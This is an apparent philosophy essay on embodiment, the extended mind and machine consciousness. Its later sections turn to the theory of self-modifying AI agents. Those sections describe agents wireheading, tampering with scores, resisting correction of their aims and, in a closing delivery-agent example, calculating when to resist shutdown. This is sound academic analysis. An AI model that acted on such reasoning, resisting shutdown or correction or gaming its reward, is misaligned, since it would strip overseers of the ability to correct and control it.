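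An extra thumb is the opposite case, a body part that nobody was born with. Paulina Kieliba and colleagues (2021) trained people for five days to use a robotic thumb strapped to the side of the hand and controlled by pressing with their toes. The participants learned to use it even when they were distracted or could not see it, and reported a stronger sense that it was part of their bodies. Brain scans taken without the device showed that the patterns for the natural fingers had become slightly less distinct from one another. Using the thumb had changed how the brain represents the hand, but this doesn't show that the brain had given the thumb a place next to the other fingers in its map of the hand.

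### Three meanings of "embodied"

Researchers often describe a tool or prosthesis as "embodied" when they find one of these effects. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* uses the term for a group of related changes, but distinguishes between feeling that a tool belongs to your body, feeling that you control it, and showing a change in your body schema. When comparing bodies and tools, it helps to separate three questions.

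The first question is whether the brain controls the device as it controls a limb. Brain scans and measurements of movement can help to answer this. The best evidence about prostheses comes from a visual area of the brain, so it shows more about how the brain classifies them than about how it moves them.

The second question is whether the person feels that the device is theirs. Psychologists study this with the rubber hand illusion. If an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in front of someone while stroking their real hand out of sight, they may begin to feel that the rubber hand is their own, although they can't move it. *Multisensory integration induces body ownership of a handtool, but not any handtool* reports a similar illusion with chopsticks. The illusion was stronger in people who were good at using chopsticks, but a teacup did not produce it.

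People can also control a device without feeling that it is theirs. Maimon-Mor and Makin report that people with one hand are on the whole neutral about whether their prosthesis feels like part of their body, though those who use it more tend to feel this more strongly. In the virtual reality study *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* (2026), the feeling varied with the limb's speed even though the limb moved by itself.

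The third question is whether the device is part of the person. We can't infer this from the answers to the other two. An amputee's brain may control a phantom hand much as it controlled the real one, and he may feel that the hand is his, but it can't be part of him because it doesn't exist. After some strokes, a patient cannot move his left arm and insists that it belongs to somebody else, but the arm is still part of him.

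The title of *Tool-use Leads to Bodily Extension, but not Bodily Incorporation*, a commentary on another experiment, draws a related distinction. A rake can extend what a monkey's body can do without becoming part of that body. Deciding whether the rake has become part of the monkey requires knowing what makes anything part of an animal, which we cannot learn from a scan of the monkey's brain.

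## Where the user ends and the tools begin

If a brain scan cannot show whether a rake has become part of a monkey, it also cannot show whether the monkey's hand is part of the monkey or one of its tools. Anyone who calls the hand a tool has to say what uses it. This is difficult because the reasons for calling the hand a tool usually apply to the proposed user too.

### The shrinking user

Suppose we take away everything a shoemaker uses. His knife goes first and then, if Butler is right, his hands and eyes. He writes most customers' measurements in an order book, but he knows his regular customers' by heart. If the order book is a tool, the parts of his brain that store the other measurements seem to be tools as well. So do the parts that find words, recognise faces and keep track of which shoe he is halfway through mending. Taking these away too leaves only something that wants things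 and makes decisions. But dementia can change what a man wants, so his wants seem to depend on his brain as well.

The reasoning behind this subtraction is roughly:

1. If a person does something by means of a thing, that thing is his tool and not a part of him.
2. Whatever a person does, he does by means of his hands, his eyes, a region of his brain or some other part of his body.
3. So no working part of his body is part of him.

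Plato would reject line 2 because he thought the soul does some things without any bodily organ. On his view, the subtraction stops at an immaterial soul. But if the shoemaker's brain supplies his memories and character, as evidence from brain damage suggests, his soul may be exactly like his neighbour's.

A materialist might stop subtracting tools when he reaches a central part of the brain that is in charge. But that part is made of cells that also do jobs, so he needs a reason not to subtract them too. He also has to say how much the central part can do. If it understands the choices it makes, it needs some memory and perception of its own, and it begins to look like a little man in the head. If it picks between options without understanding them, it resembles a tossed coin more than a shoemaker using his tools.

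Or we could say that the shoemaker is a pattern in how parts work together, so we can replace any part as long as the pattern continues. This is the idea behind comparing minds to software.

The simplest response is to reject line 1. An oak takes in water by means of its roots, and the roots are part of the oak. Similarly, the shoemaker can be a whole organism that grips by means of its hands and remembers by means of its brain. This seems right, and it prevents the subtraction from removing any part of his body. But it leaves open where the organism ends, since a man's heart may keep time by means of a pacemaker.

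Finally, we could accept line 3 and say that nothing is left over because there never was a user, as the Buddhists did when they described seeing as the result of many conditions that no agent owns. Anyone who says this should probably also give up the word "tool", since an object that nothing uses is not a tool.

### Otto's notebook

If an organism can act with its own parts, perhaps some of a person's parts are outside their skin. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that parts of a person's mind can be outside their skin.

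Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. They think we would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and that we should therefore count the computer's work too, since the only difference is that it happens outside her skull.

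Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He hears of the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. They say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

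They pick out four features that make this a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that Otto opened once would not qualify, and for most people the internet fails several of the conditions. But a husband whose wife remembers all their appointments might have some of his beliefs in her head. Wheeler, who sets out the same view, says that a phone can literally be part of its owner's memory.

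One objection is that somebody could steal Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could interfere with Inga's brain, or she could get drunk, but she still has her beliefs in the meantime. Another objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. They answer that the robot in *The Terminator* recalls things by seeing them displayed in front of him, and we don't say that he has no memories.

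These replies are good, but someone could agree that Otto's notebook is like Inga's memory and infer that neither is part of the mind. Butler reasoned this way when he argued that an eye is like a microscope and concluded that the eye is not part of us. Clark and Chalmers, who conclude instead that a notebook can be part of us, say that a person who took Butler's line consistently would have to shrink the self to whatever is passing through her mind at the moment. Inga would then have almost nothing in common with herself an hour ago.

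"The Extended Mind" gives a strong reason for counting Inga's memory as part of her, but it also says that Otto is spread over his body and his notebook, which doesn't follow so easily. A woman's reputation depends on what her neighbours think, yet she isn't partly inside her neighbours. Otto's belief might depend on the notebook in the same way, without the notebook being part of Otto.

### Tools all the way down

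Clark later went further, denying in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that there is a central self for which everything else is a tool. He thought a self is a loose coalition of processes, some in the brain, some in the rest of the body and some in our equipment. In *Soft selves and ecological control* (2007), he argues that such a system is still under control, but that we have to think about control in a new way to see why.

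In *The Active Body*, part of a 2008 book, Clark compares the energy different walkers need to carry a given weight a given distance. The figure is about 3.2 for Honda's robot Asimo, which precisely controls the angle of every joint, and about 0.2 for people and for one robot that lets its legs swing like pendulums. In people and in that robot, the shape of the legs does much of the work that Asimo's motors do. So the mind does not simply direct a leg the way a shoemaker directs a knife.

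He also describes an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, who asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People kept glancing back at the pattern, often both before and after picking up a block, rather than memorising the next block's colour and position in one look. When the researchers changed a block's colour while a person was looking elsewhere, the person usually did not notice. People seemed to remember only one fact at a time and to look back at the screen for the rest. Clark concludes that we use whatever mix of brain, body and surroundings gets a job done with the least effort, and that whether a resource is inside us matters only if it affects that effort.

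These findings count against a little controller in the head that perceives, plans and then gives orders, but they don't rule out a user who is copying the blocks. Clark's view makes most sense if it keeps the user but expands it to the whole coalition, which acts through its parts.

One reason to prefer a larger user is moral. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that if you make yourself really small, you can treat virtually everything as external to you. A man who smashes a plate in an argument may say his temper did it. If he can also disown his habits, his upbringing and his brain, he has never done anything. In *Building Inner Tools* (2019), Goldstone contrasts Clark's enlarged person with recent arguments that shrink the person, including some that people are not to blame for what they do.

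But an account of the self can also include too much. Suppose a prankster changes the address in Otto's notebook and Otto goes to the wrong street. If the notebook is part of Otto, the prankster has altered his mind and not just his property. That may be right, and Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. It is less appealing to say that the mistake was Otto's own, as it would be if he had misremembered the address.

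### Causes and parts

In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that the whole approach confuses causing a process with being part of it. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip expands as the room warms up, and the strip is connected to the heater that warms the room, but the strip's expansion doesn't extend into the heater or the air.

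Clark replied, in the same collection, that a single neuron does not think either. Neurons are still parts of something that thinks, so being unable to think by itself does not rule out a pencil or a notebook as a part too.

This answers the joke but not the objection, since Adams and Aizawa can still ask what makes the notebook part of Otto's mind. Clark and Chalmers sometimes invite the objection, as when they say that removing the outside component makes a person less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. Removing a chess player's kidneys would also make her less competent, but they are not part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers have a better argument about Otto. His notebook contains the information that explains why he walked to 53rd Street rather than 51st, whereas his kidneys explain only why he could walk at all.

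Adams and Aizawa's second argument is that real thinking involves states with a meaning of their own, whereas the marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention. A defender of the extended mind can reply that people sometimes think by picturing a Venn diagram, whose circles also have meaning only by convention. But whoever pictures the diagram also has to understand it, and Adams and Aizawa can say the same of Otto when he reads his notes.

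Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, accepts that a thing's role decides whether it is part of a mind, but denies that the notebook has the right role. Human memory reconstructs what it stores and does some checking in the process. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she may at once expect a longer journey home and give up her plan to eat at the café next door. Otto's other notes stay as they were until he rewrites them.

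How much this matters depends on how closely the notebook's role has to match that of human memory. If storing information and guiding action is enough, the notebook qualifies, but if the details of human memory count, it doesn't. The same question arises when people ask whether a computer could have a mind.

### Minds as software

Comparing the mind to software and the body to hardware keeps an important feature of tool use, since hardware, like a tool, can be replaced. A word processor can move from an old laptop to a new one and still be the same program. The comparison also fits Descartes's craftsman with a faulty tool, since a faulty memory chip can ruin a calculation even when the program has no mistakes.

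But a program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. It does not operate the computer as a separate user, any more than a recipe operates an oven.

The comparison is therefore closer to Aristotle's, in which the soul is like a craft, than to Plato's, in which it is like a craftsman. It also raises the same question about what has the craft. A man who says he is software running on his brain has not identified a user separate from the brain. He may mean that he is a brain working in a certain way, in which case he could not leave it. Or he may mean that he is a pattern, which engineers could in principle copy onto two machines. The two resulting people would have his memories, but they could not both be him, because they would not be the same person as each other.

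Functionalists have a serious argument that the material of a brain does not matter. Hilary Putnam held that to be capable of feeling pain is to have the right functional organisation. As Kleiner explains in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, he also required that the creature not divide into parts that each have that organisation, which stops a swarm of bees from counting as one large animal in pain. Nothing in this requires nerve cells. A famous thought experiment supports the same conclusion:

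1. Engineers replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the cells did.
2. So her behaviour stays the same throughout.
3. Losing one cell would not make her unconscious, and it is hard to believe that her consciousness could fade away while she went on talking and acting as before.
4. So she would still be conscious when her whole brain was silicon.

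The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) collects objections to this argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The philosopher Ned Block says the argument assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on living cells, hers *would* fade, and she might not notice. Others doubt that engineers could carry out the first step. Neurons signal to one another partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them.

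These facts show that an artificial cell would have to do far more than pass on signals, although they don't show that making one is impossible. But if it had to manage its own chemistry and repair itself, it would closely resemble a living cell. We would then learn little from the experiment about a computer, which does neither.

### Hardware that takes its skills with it

Even ordinary software can move between machines only because engineers design chips so that the same program gives the same result on any of them. This uses energy because the machine has to keep correcting small errors. In a 2022 paper on a way of training neural networks, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving up this advantage. Each machine would learn to work with the quirks of its own parts. It could run on far less power, but the settings it learned would be useless in any other machine and would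 be lost when it broke. Hinton called this "mortal computation".

Seth describes an early case of hardware that was hard to replace. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure chips, and some of the chips worked only at a certain room temperature. He tried to solve this by running the process in fridges set to different temperatures.

Hinton thought that a mortal machine could pass on its abilities by training a new machine to give the same answers. This would be like a master teaching an apprentice. The skill survives, but nobody thinks that the apprentice is the master, so this kind of transfer offers little hope to someone who wants to outlive his brain.

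Seth argues that if brains compute at all, they probably do so in this mortal way, because they use so little energy. If he is right, a mind could not move from a brain to a computer as a word processor moves between laptops. His argument leaves open whether a computer could have a mind of its own. A digital computer might simulate a mortal computation, at least roughly. Seth accepts that it is debatable whether consciousness would require the exact computation or only the same overall behaviour.

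### Seth's living brain

Seth claims more broadly that a brain has no sharp boundary between "mindware" and "wetware". His view, biological naturalism, is that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

He thinks that perception consists of the brain's best guesses about the causes of its sensory signals, which it keeps correcting. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body, such as its blood pressure, and their main job is to keep the body within the limits in which it can live. Emotions, he suggests, are what this regulation feels like. The cells that produce these guesses are constantly rebuilding themselves, so there is no dividing line between staying alive and thinking like the one between a computer's power supply and its program. He introduces this part of his argument with a remark by Jonas about organisms having to keep going to exist.

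Seth does not claim to have disproved the view that computation is enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports his position that if the right computation does not guarantee consciousness, that is very probably enough to rule out consciousness in digital computers, whether or not consciousness requires life. A reader can therefore accept his doubts about computers but reject his theory about living things.

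One of those doubts concerns simulation. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer forecasting rain, so a simulated brain need not be conscious. In an online discussion, *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a commenter replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both are right, and Seth himself says that simulating a thing produces the thing when it is a computation. The examples therefore don't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

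Some replies come from people sympathetic to his view. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that consciousness is biological but doubts that living things act to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in his den, where little surprises him, but he must go out into an uncertain world to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they chose a good moment. Godfrey-Smith says the point of the action in both cases is to get something done.

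Kleiner objects that most of the features Seth mentions are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already build systems that predict their inputs, and Hinton had industrial uses in mind for mortal computation. If such features are what matter, a biological naturalist must either readily call some future machines alive or keep switching to features that engineers have not yet copied. Seth already accepts part of the first option, because he says that a machine could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive. But until he says what counts as being alive, it will be hard to tell whether a new machine is a counterexample to his theory or an example of it. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, mentions hybrids of living and engineered material, which make it even harder to decide what is alive.

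If Seth is right, the brain is a bad example of replaceable hardware, and the conscious user of a hand is probably a living body. But his argument is about consciousness, and he accepts that computers can have at least some forms of intelligence. A program could plan a journey or direct a robot's arm without feeling anything. If so, we can ask where the program ends and its tools begin, as we asked about the shoemaker.

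*From cacophony to hierarchy* raises a version of this question when it asks what "this AI system" refers to. The phrase could mean the stored numbers that determine how a model responds, one running copy of the model, or that copy together with its files and search tools. A copy that reads and trusts a file of its own notes before every task is in much the same position as Otto, although unlike Otto, it may also be able to rewrite the program that does the reading.

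## Agents that can rewrite their own programs: the theory

A shoemaker sharpening his knife uses his hands, eyes and judgment. The sharpening doesn't change any of these, so he can still see if he has spoiled the edge and start again. An agent that rewrites the program it thinks with has to use that same program to do the rewriting. If it damages the part that detects mistakes, it may never find the damage.

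People experience a mild version of this. A man who drinks for courage before a speech is changing the judgment he needs to decide when to stop drinking.

A Platonist can still say that one part of the program rewrites another, and that a part that never changes is the user. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system like this, which may alter only a small component and some surrounding software while its main model stays frozen. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, an agent that can alter even the standard by which it judges alterations. It argues that such an agent can be called the same system only relative to whatever we choose to treat as fixed.

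In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its aim. Its aim is a rule that scores possible futures, which economists call a utility function. The agent does not have to want anything the way people do.

### A player outside the game

Many mathematical models of rational action put the agent outside the world it acts on. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every one that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

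*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent like this to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist for the same reason. AIXI's policy, the rule that determines its next action from what it has seen, stays the same whatever happens in the environment. AIXI could not occur in any of the worlds it considers, because a computer could run any of those worlds but no computer could run AIXI.

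In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that AIXI can, in a sense, represent its own destruction, although the opposite seems to follow. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than one. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that no observation comes, after which the agent can do nothing more. They prove that an agent like AIXI behaves as if death were an endless state with zero reward.

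*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a careful action with a reward of 1 and a bold action with a reward of 2. Half the time, the bold action ends the game before the agent receives the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always being careful is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always being bold is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent is careful.

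If we subtract 3 from every reward, being careful is worth −2 and being bold is worth −1/3, so the agent is bold, because an early end spares it further losses. In most models of choice, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change what the agent chooses. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it has a better option, and that if rewards are always negative, it seeks death.

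Wyeth and Hutter think that treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as treating it as the chance of death, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying.

Even on the death reading, AIXI can represent only the end of its interaction with the environment, not a change in how it chooses actions. It can allow for something like a fatal heart attack, but not for something like frontotemporal dementia, after which it would go on acting with a different character. Self-modification also changes an agent that goes on acting, so AIXI cannot represent it either.

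### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to affect. Emmy has no screen or controller marking where she stops and the world starts. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can think about and improve herself, and an accident can damage her.

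Even choosing is puzzling for Emmy. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To compare the two, she might calculate how much money she can expect if she takes the five. But she gives taking the five a probability of zero, so the standard formula requires dividing zero by zero. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because he doesn't have to predict his own choices.

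For Emmy, a future version of herself is one more part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant infer that there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares her aims and making sure her own aims stay the same. She can get more done by making a tool, making another agent or altering herself. In each case, she arranges matter now so that it will do something later.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds that it may be impossible to define what counts as self-modification for an agent like this. For example, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed how it will behave just by driving.

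A model like AIXI separates the user from his tools, as Plato did, but a model like Emmy does not. This shows that Plato's picture is a poor fit for any agent whose actions can affect the machinery that chooses them, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about people.

Nobody has a full theory of agents like Emmy. In their survey of attempts to put AIXI inside its world, Wyeth and Hutter favour a version that treats its own actions as produced by the same kind of process as everything else. But that version has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what improving itself would mean. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and made the agent just a string of bits in the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

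### A rewrite that might change the aim

Suppose an agent aims to deliver as many parcels as possible to the right addresses over the next 100 days. At 10 a day, it will deliver 1,000. It could instead spend 5 days rewriting its program and then deliver 12 a day for the other 95 days, for a total of 1,140.

The rewrite keeps the agent's aim only with probability *p*. Otherwise, the new version will take 12 parcels a day to houses with red doors regardless of their labels, and those deliveries are worthless by the agent's present aim.

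If the agent judges the rewrite by its present aim, the rewrite is worth 1,140*p* parcels on average. That is more than 1,000, and so worthwhile, only if *p* is above about 0.877. If the agent instead uses whatever aim the new version turns out to have, the rewrite is worth 1,140 deliveries whether they go to the right addresses or to red doors, so it is worthwhile at any value of *p*, even zero.

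Whether the rewrite is worthwhile also depends on *T*, the number of days left. Judged by the agent's present aim, it is worthwhile if 12(*T* − 5)*p* is more than 10*T*, where *p* is the probability that the aim survives. With 30 days left, a rewrite that is certain to keep the aim only breaks even. As *T* grows, the break-even probability falls towards 10/12, or about 0.833, but stays above it, so the agent should refuse a rewrite that is only 80 per cent likely to keep its aim, however many days are left.

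This sum doesn't include the agent's own survival. The count is the same whether the original agent, a repaired version of it or a new agent with the same aim drives the van on day six.

An agent that judges rewrites by its present aim can still have good reason to risk losing that aim. Suppose the agent could make ten rewrites in a row, each of which took no time, made it 20 per cent faster and had a 95 per cent chance of keeping the aim. Each rewrite would increase the number of parcels it could expect to deliver to the right addresses. After all ten, the agent would be more than six times as fast, but there would be only about a 60 per cent chance that it still aimed to deliver parcels to the right addresses. On average it would still deliver 3.7 times as many as before, so it should make all ten.

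### Which aim judges the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved theorems about this contrast. Their agents can change their own policy or utility function at every step. The paper defines three types of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the results.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the aim it will have at that moment. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to adopt an aim that gives every possible future the highest score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 for ever. It then has no reason to play chess, though it may have a reason to stop anyone changing it back. The delivery agent that judges by its future aim would do the same, since an aim that anything satisfies is easier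 to meet than one that involves red doors.

An "ignorant" agent judges possible futures by its current goal, but predicts them as if it will keep following its current policy. It therefore rates a harmless rewrite and a disastrous one equally. It doesn't try to change itself, but it might by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on a dualistic model, in which actions never affect the agent, are typically ignorant in this sense.

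A "realistic" agent also scores the future by its present aim, but takes into account that its later versions will do the acting. The main theorem says that if such an agent starts by choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will do as well by the original aim as the original policy would have done. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose some new policy would do worse, by the original aim, after an observation that might occur.
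2. The agent gives every observation some probability, so the new policy has a lower expected score than the old one.
3. An agent that chooses optimally will not adopt a policy with a lower expected score.
4. So whatever policy it adopts is itself optimal by the original aim, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved the weaker result that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues also allows changes that gain the agent nothing, and shows that these are harmless.

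"Harmless" here means harmless to the original aim. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent given the wrong aim will resist its designers' attempts to correct that aim. If the designers meant the agent's aim to develop as it learned, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the scoreboard without changing its aim.

The theorem's model also differs from the delivery agent's situation. In the model, an agent knows exactly which policy or aim it is switching to, so *p* is always 0 or 1. An agent that has to estimate *p* can get it wrong.

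### Small errors

Everitt and colleagues' agents never choose badly. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens when agents are slightly imperfect in one of four ways. An agent may choose actions that are not quite the best, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong aim, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or slightly too little patience.

If an agent's goals, beliefs or patience are slightly wrong, this does some damage, but the damage does not grow as the agent keeps rewriting itself. The agent still does what is best by its own nearly correct standards, so it never makes itself worse by them. But an agent that doesn't always choose the best action can, in the worst case, get exponentially worse.

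The reason is that these agents discount the future. If a full day's deliveries are worth 1, and each day counts for 99 per cent as much as the day before, all the agent's future work is worth at most 100. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.1, a tenth of a day's work, it could accept a rewrite on day one that makes all its deliveries worthless from about day 690 onwards. It could do so because the loss is less than 0.1 when valued on day one, even though it will be 100 when valued on day 690.

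If the agent's choices fall short of optimal by at most ε and its discount factor is γ, the loss at step *t* can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the maximum possible loss. An agent with the same fault that cannot rewrite itself never falls more than ε short.

This loss should seem small to someone who really cares less about distant days, but it matters to designers who discount only to make the calculation manageable, as they often do. The result concerns the worst case. Tětek and colleagues claim that nobody can guarantee such agents won't deteriorate this badly, not that they usually would.

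### Trusting a successor's proofs

A cautious agent might refuse any rewrite it could not prove safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this idea in *Tiling Agents* (2013). According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, the name refers to an agent that makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

Suppose the delivery agent acts only when it has a proof that an action is safe, and wants to hand its round to a faster version that works the same way. The new version is useful partly because it will find proofs that the old one would not, so the old one can't check them all beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to planning a drive to an unfamiliar city. You plan the route but not each step, and trust your later self to manage the rest. So the agent needs a general rule that whatever the new version proves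 is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. In symbols, with □*P* meaning "*P* is provable", it is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

In words, if a system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can already prove *P*. The trouble for the delivery agent follows in a few steps:

1. The old and new versions use the same system of proof.
2. Suppose the old version can prove, for every statement, that if the system proves it, it is true.
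3. Then it can prove this for the statement "0 = 1".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that 0 = 1.
5. So its system is inconsistent, and its proofs are worthless.

A consistent agent therefore cannot prove that a successor with the same system is reliable. It could prove this of a successor with a weaker system, but each later successor would need a weaker system still, which is undesirable for an agent meant to improve itself. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

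Trusting successors without any proof leads to a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point. Today it leaves the job to tomorrow's version, trusting that version to do it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox.

The obstacle may matter less to agents that do not require proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the obstacle as limiting self-improvement rather than making it impossible.

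This seems right for the delivery agent, which only needs *p* to be above 0.877. But the agent still needs a source for its value of *p*.

### Testing a rewrite before accepting it

The obvious way to estimate *p* is to test the new version first. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic checker could always tell a real improvement from a false one. They prove that no checker can do this for every possible program, if it must always reach a verdict:

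1. Suppose a checker always gives a verdict, and the verdict is always right.
2. Write a new version that runs the checker on itself, then works badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it.
3. If the checker accepts it, the new version is no improvement.
4. If the checker rejects it, the new version is an improvement.
5. Either way the verdict is wrong, so there is no such checker.

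A checker that errs at random at most a third of the time is also impossible. The same is true of a search that only has to find some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. They think the perverse program in line 2 models what happens in practice when a system that proposes changes learns to satisfy the checker instead of the people who wrote it. But the proof rules out only a checker that both never accepts a bad change and never refuses a good one. A checker that refuses everything is safe, and a less strict one could let an agent improve for a long time while missing some opportunities.

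Perfect checking becomes possible again if the test has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, because the checker can run them all. But the checking is perfect only by the standard of the test. For example, a version that skips all maintenance on the van might deliver more parcels during a 30-day test, after which the van breaks down. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true score.

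A rewrite can also damage the agent's ability to learn without changing its aim. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a 2025 finding of this by Wang and colleagues. If an agent keeps enlarging the range of patterns it can fit, it may reach a point where a limited amount of correction no longer teaches it anything general. The delivery agent might perfectly explain every traffic jam of the past month and be no better at predicting tomorrow's.

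Most of these results concern idealised agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says it is still an open question how far such guarantees hold when a system based on a language model repeatedly revises its own method of improvement.

### What the delivery agent depends on

A shoemaker can change his knife without risking his life or his ambitions. Changing the delivery agent's program is riskier, because the program carries out the agent's thinking, determines how many parcels it can deliver and contains its aim.

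The table shows what four events would do to each kind of dependence.

| Event | Does the agent still exist? | What can it do afterwards? | Does it reach its original aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewrite that keeps the aim | Probably | Deliver 12 a day | Yes, better than before |
| A rewrite that changes the aim | Disputed | Deliver 12 a day | No |
| Deletion, with another machine taking over at 12 a day | No | Nothing | Yes, better than before |
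| Deletion, with no replacement | No | Nothing | No |

The agent depends on its present program for its existence only if a large enough rewrite would make it a different agent. People will disagree about that, as they do about whether a man with dementia is still the same person. But the agent can decide what to do without answering that question. Given its present aim, it should prefer being deleted and replaced by an agent with the same aim to surviving with a preference for red doors.

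The delivery agent's aim comes from its present program, although a different program could achieve it. Plato's soul can judge its body from outside because its aims do not come from the body. The agent cannot judge its program from outside, because it has to judge any change to its aim by the aim it happens to have now. A version of the agent with a different aim would judge the same change differently.

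### Protecting aims and protecting oneself

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable agent would protect both its aims and itself. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) sets out his view, such an agent would try to become more efficient, keep its goal from changing, gain resources and avoid destruction, although nobody had programmed it to do any of these things. *Existential Indifference* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Nick Bostrom (2012), and stresses that it derives self-preservation from the agent's other goals without assuming that the agent values its own existence. Combining the two, we get:

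1. An agent chooses what best serves its present aim.
2. Its aim will usually fare better if its later versions share it.
3. So it will usually protect its aim.
4. Its aim will usually fare better if something that pursues it goes on working.
5. Usually the agent itself is the best candidate.
6. So it will usually protect its own existence, as a means.

Suppose the depot plans to switch the delivery agent off after day 50, and the agent could prevent this by spending 5 days on it. If nobody would take over the round, the agent makes 950 deliveries by preventing the shutdown and 500 by complying. If another machine would take over at the same speed, preventing the shutdown still gives 950 deliveries, but complying gives 1,000. The agent therefore has a reason to resist only if no other machine would replace it, which makes line 5 the weak point in the argument for self-preservation. The resistance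 courier who let the police shoot her had also found that her cause would do better without her.

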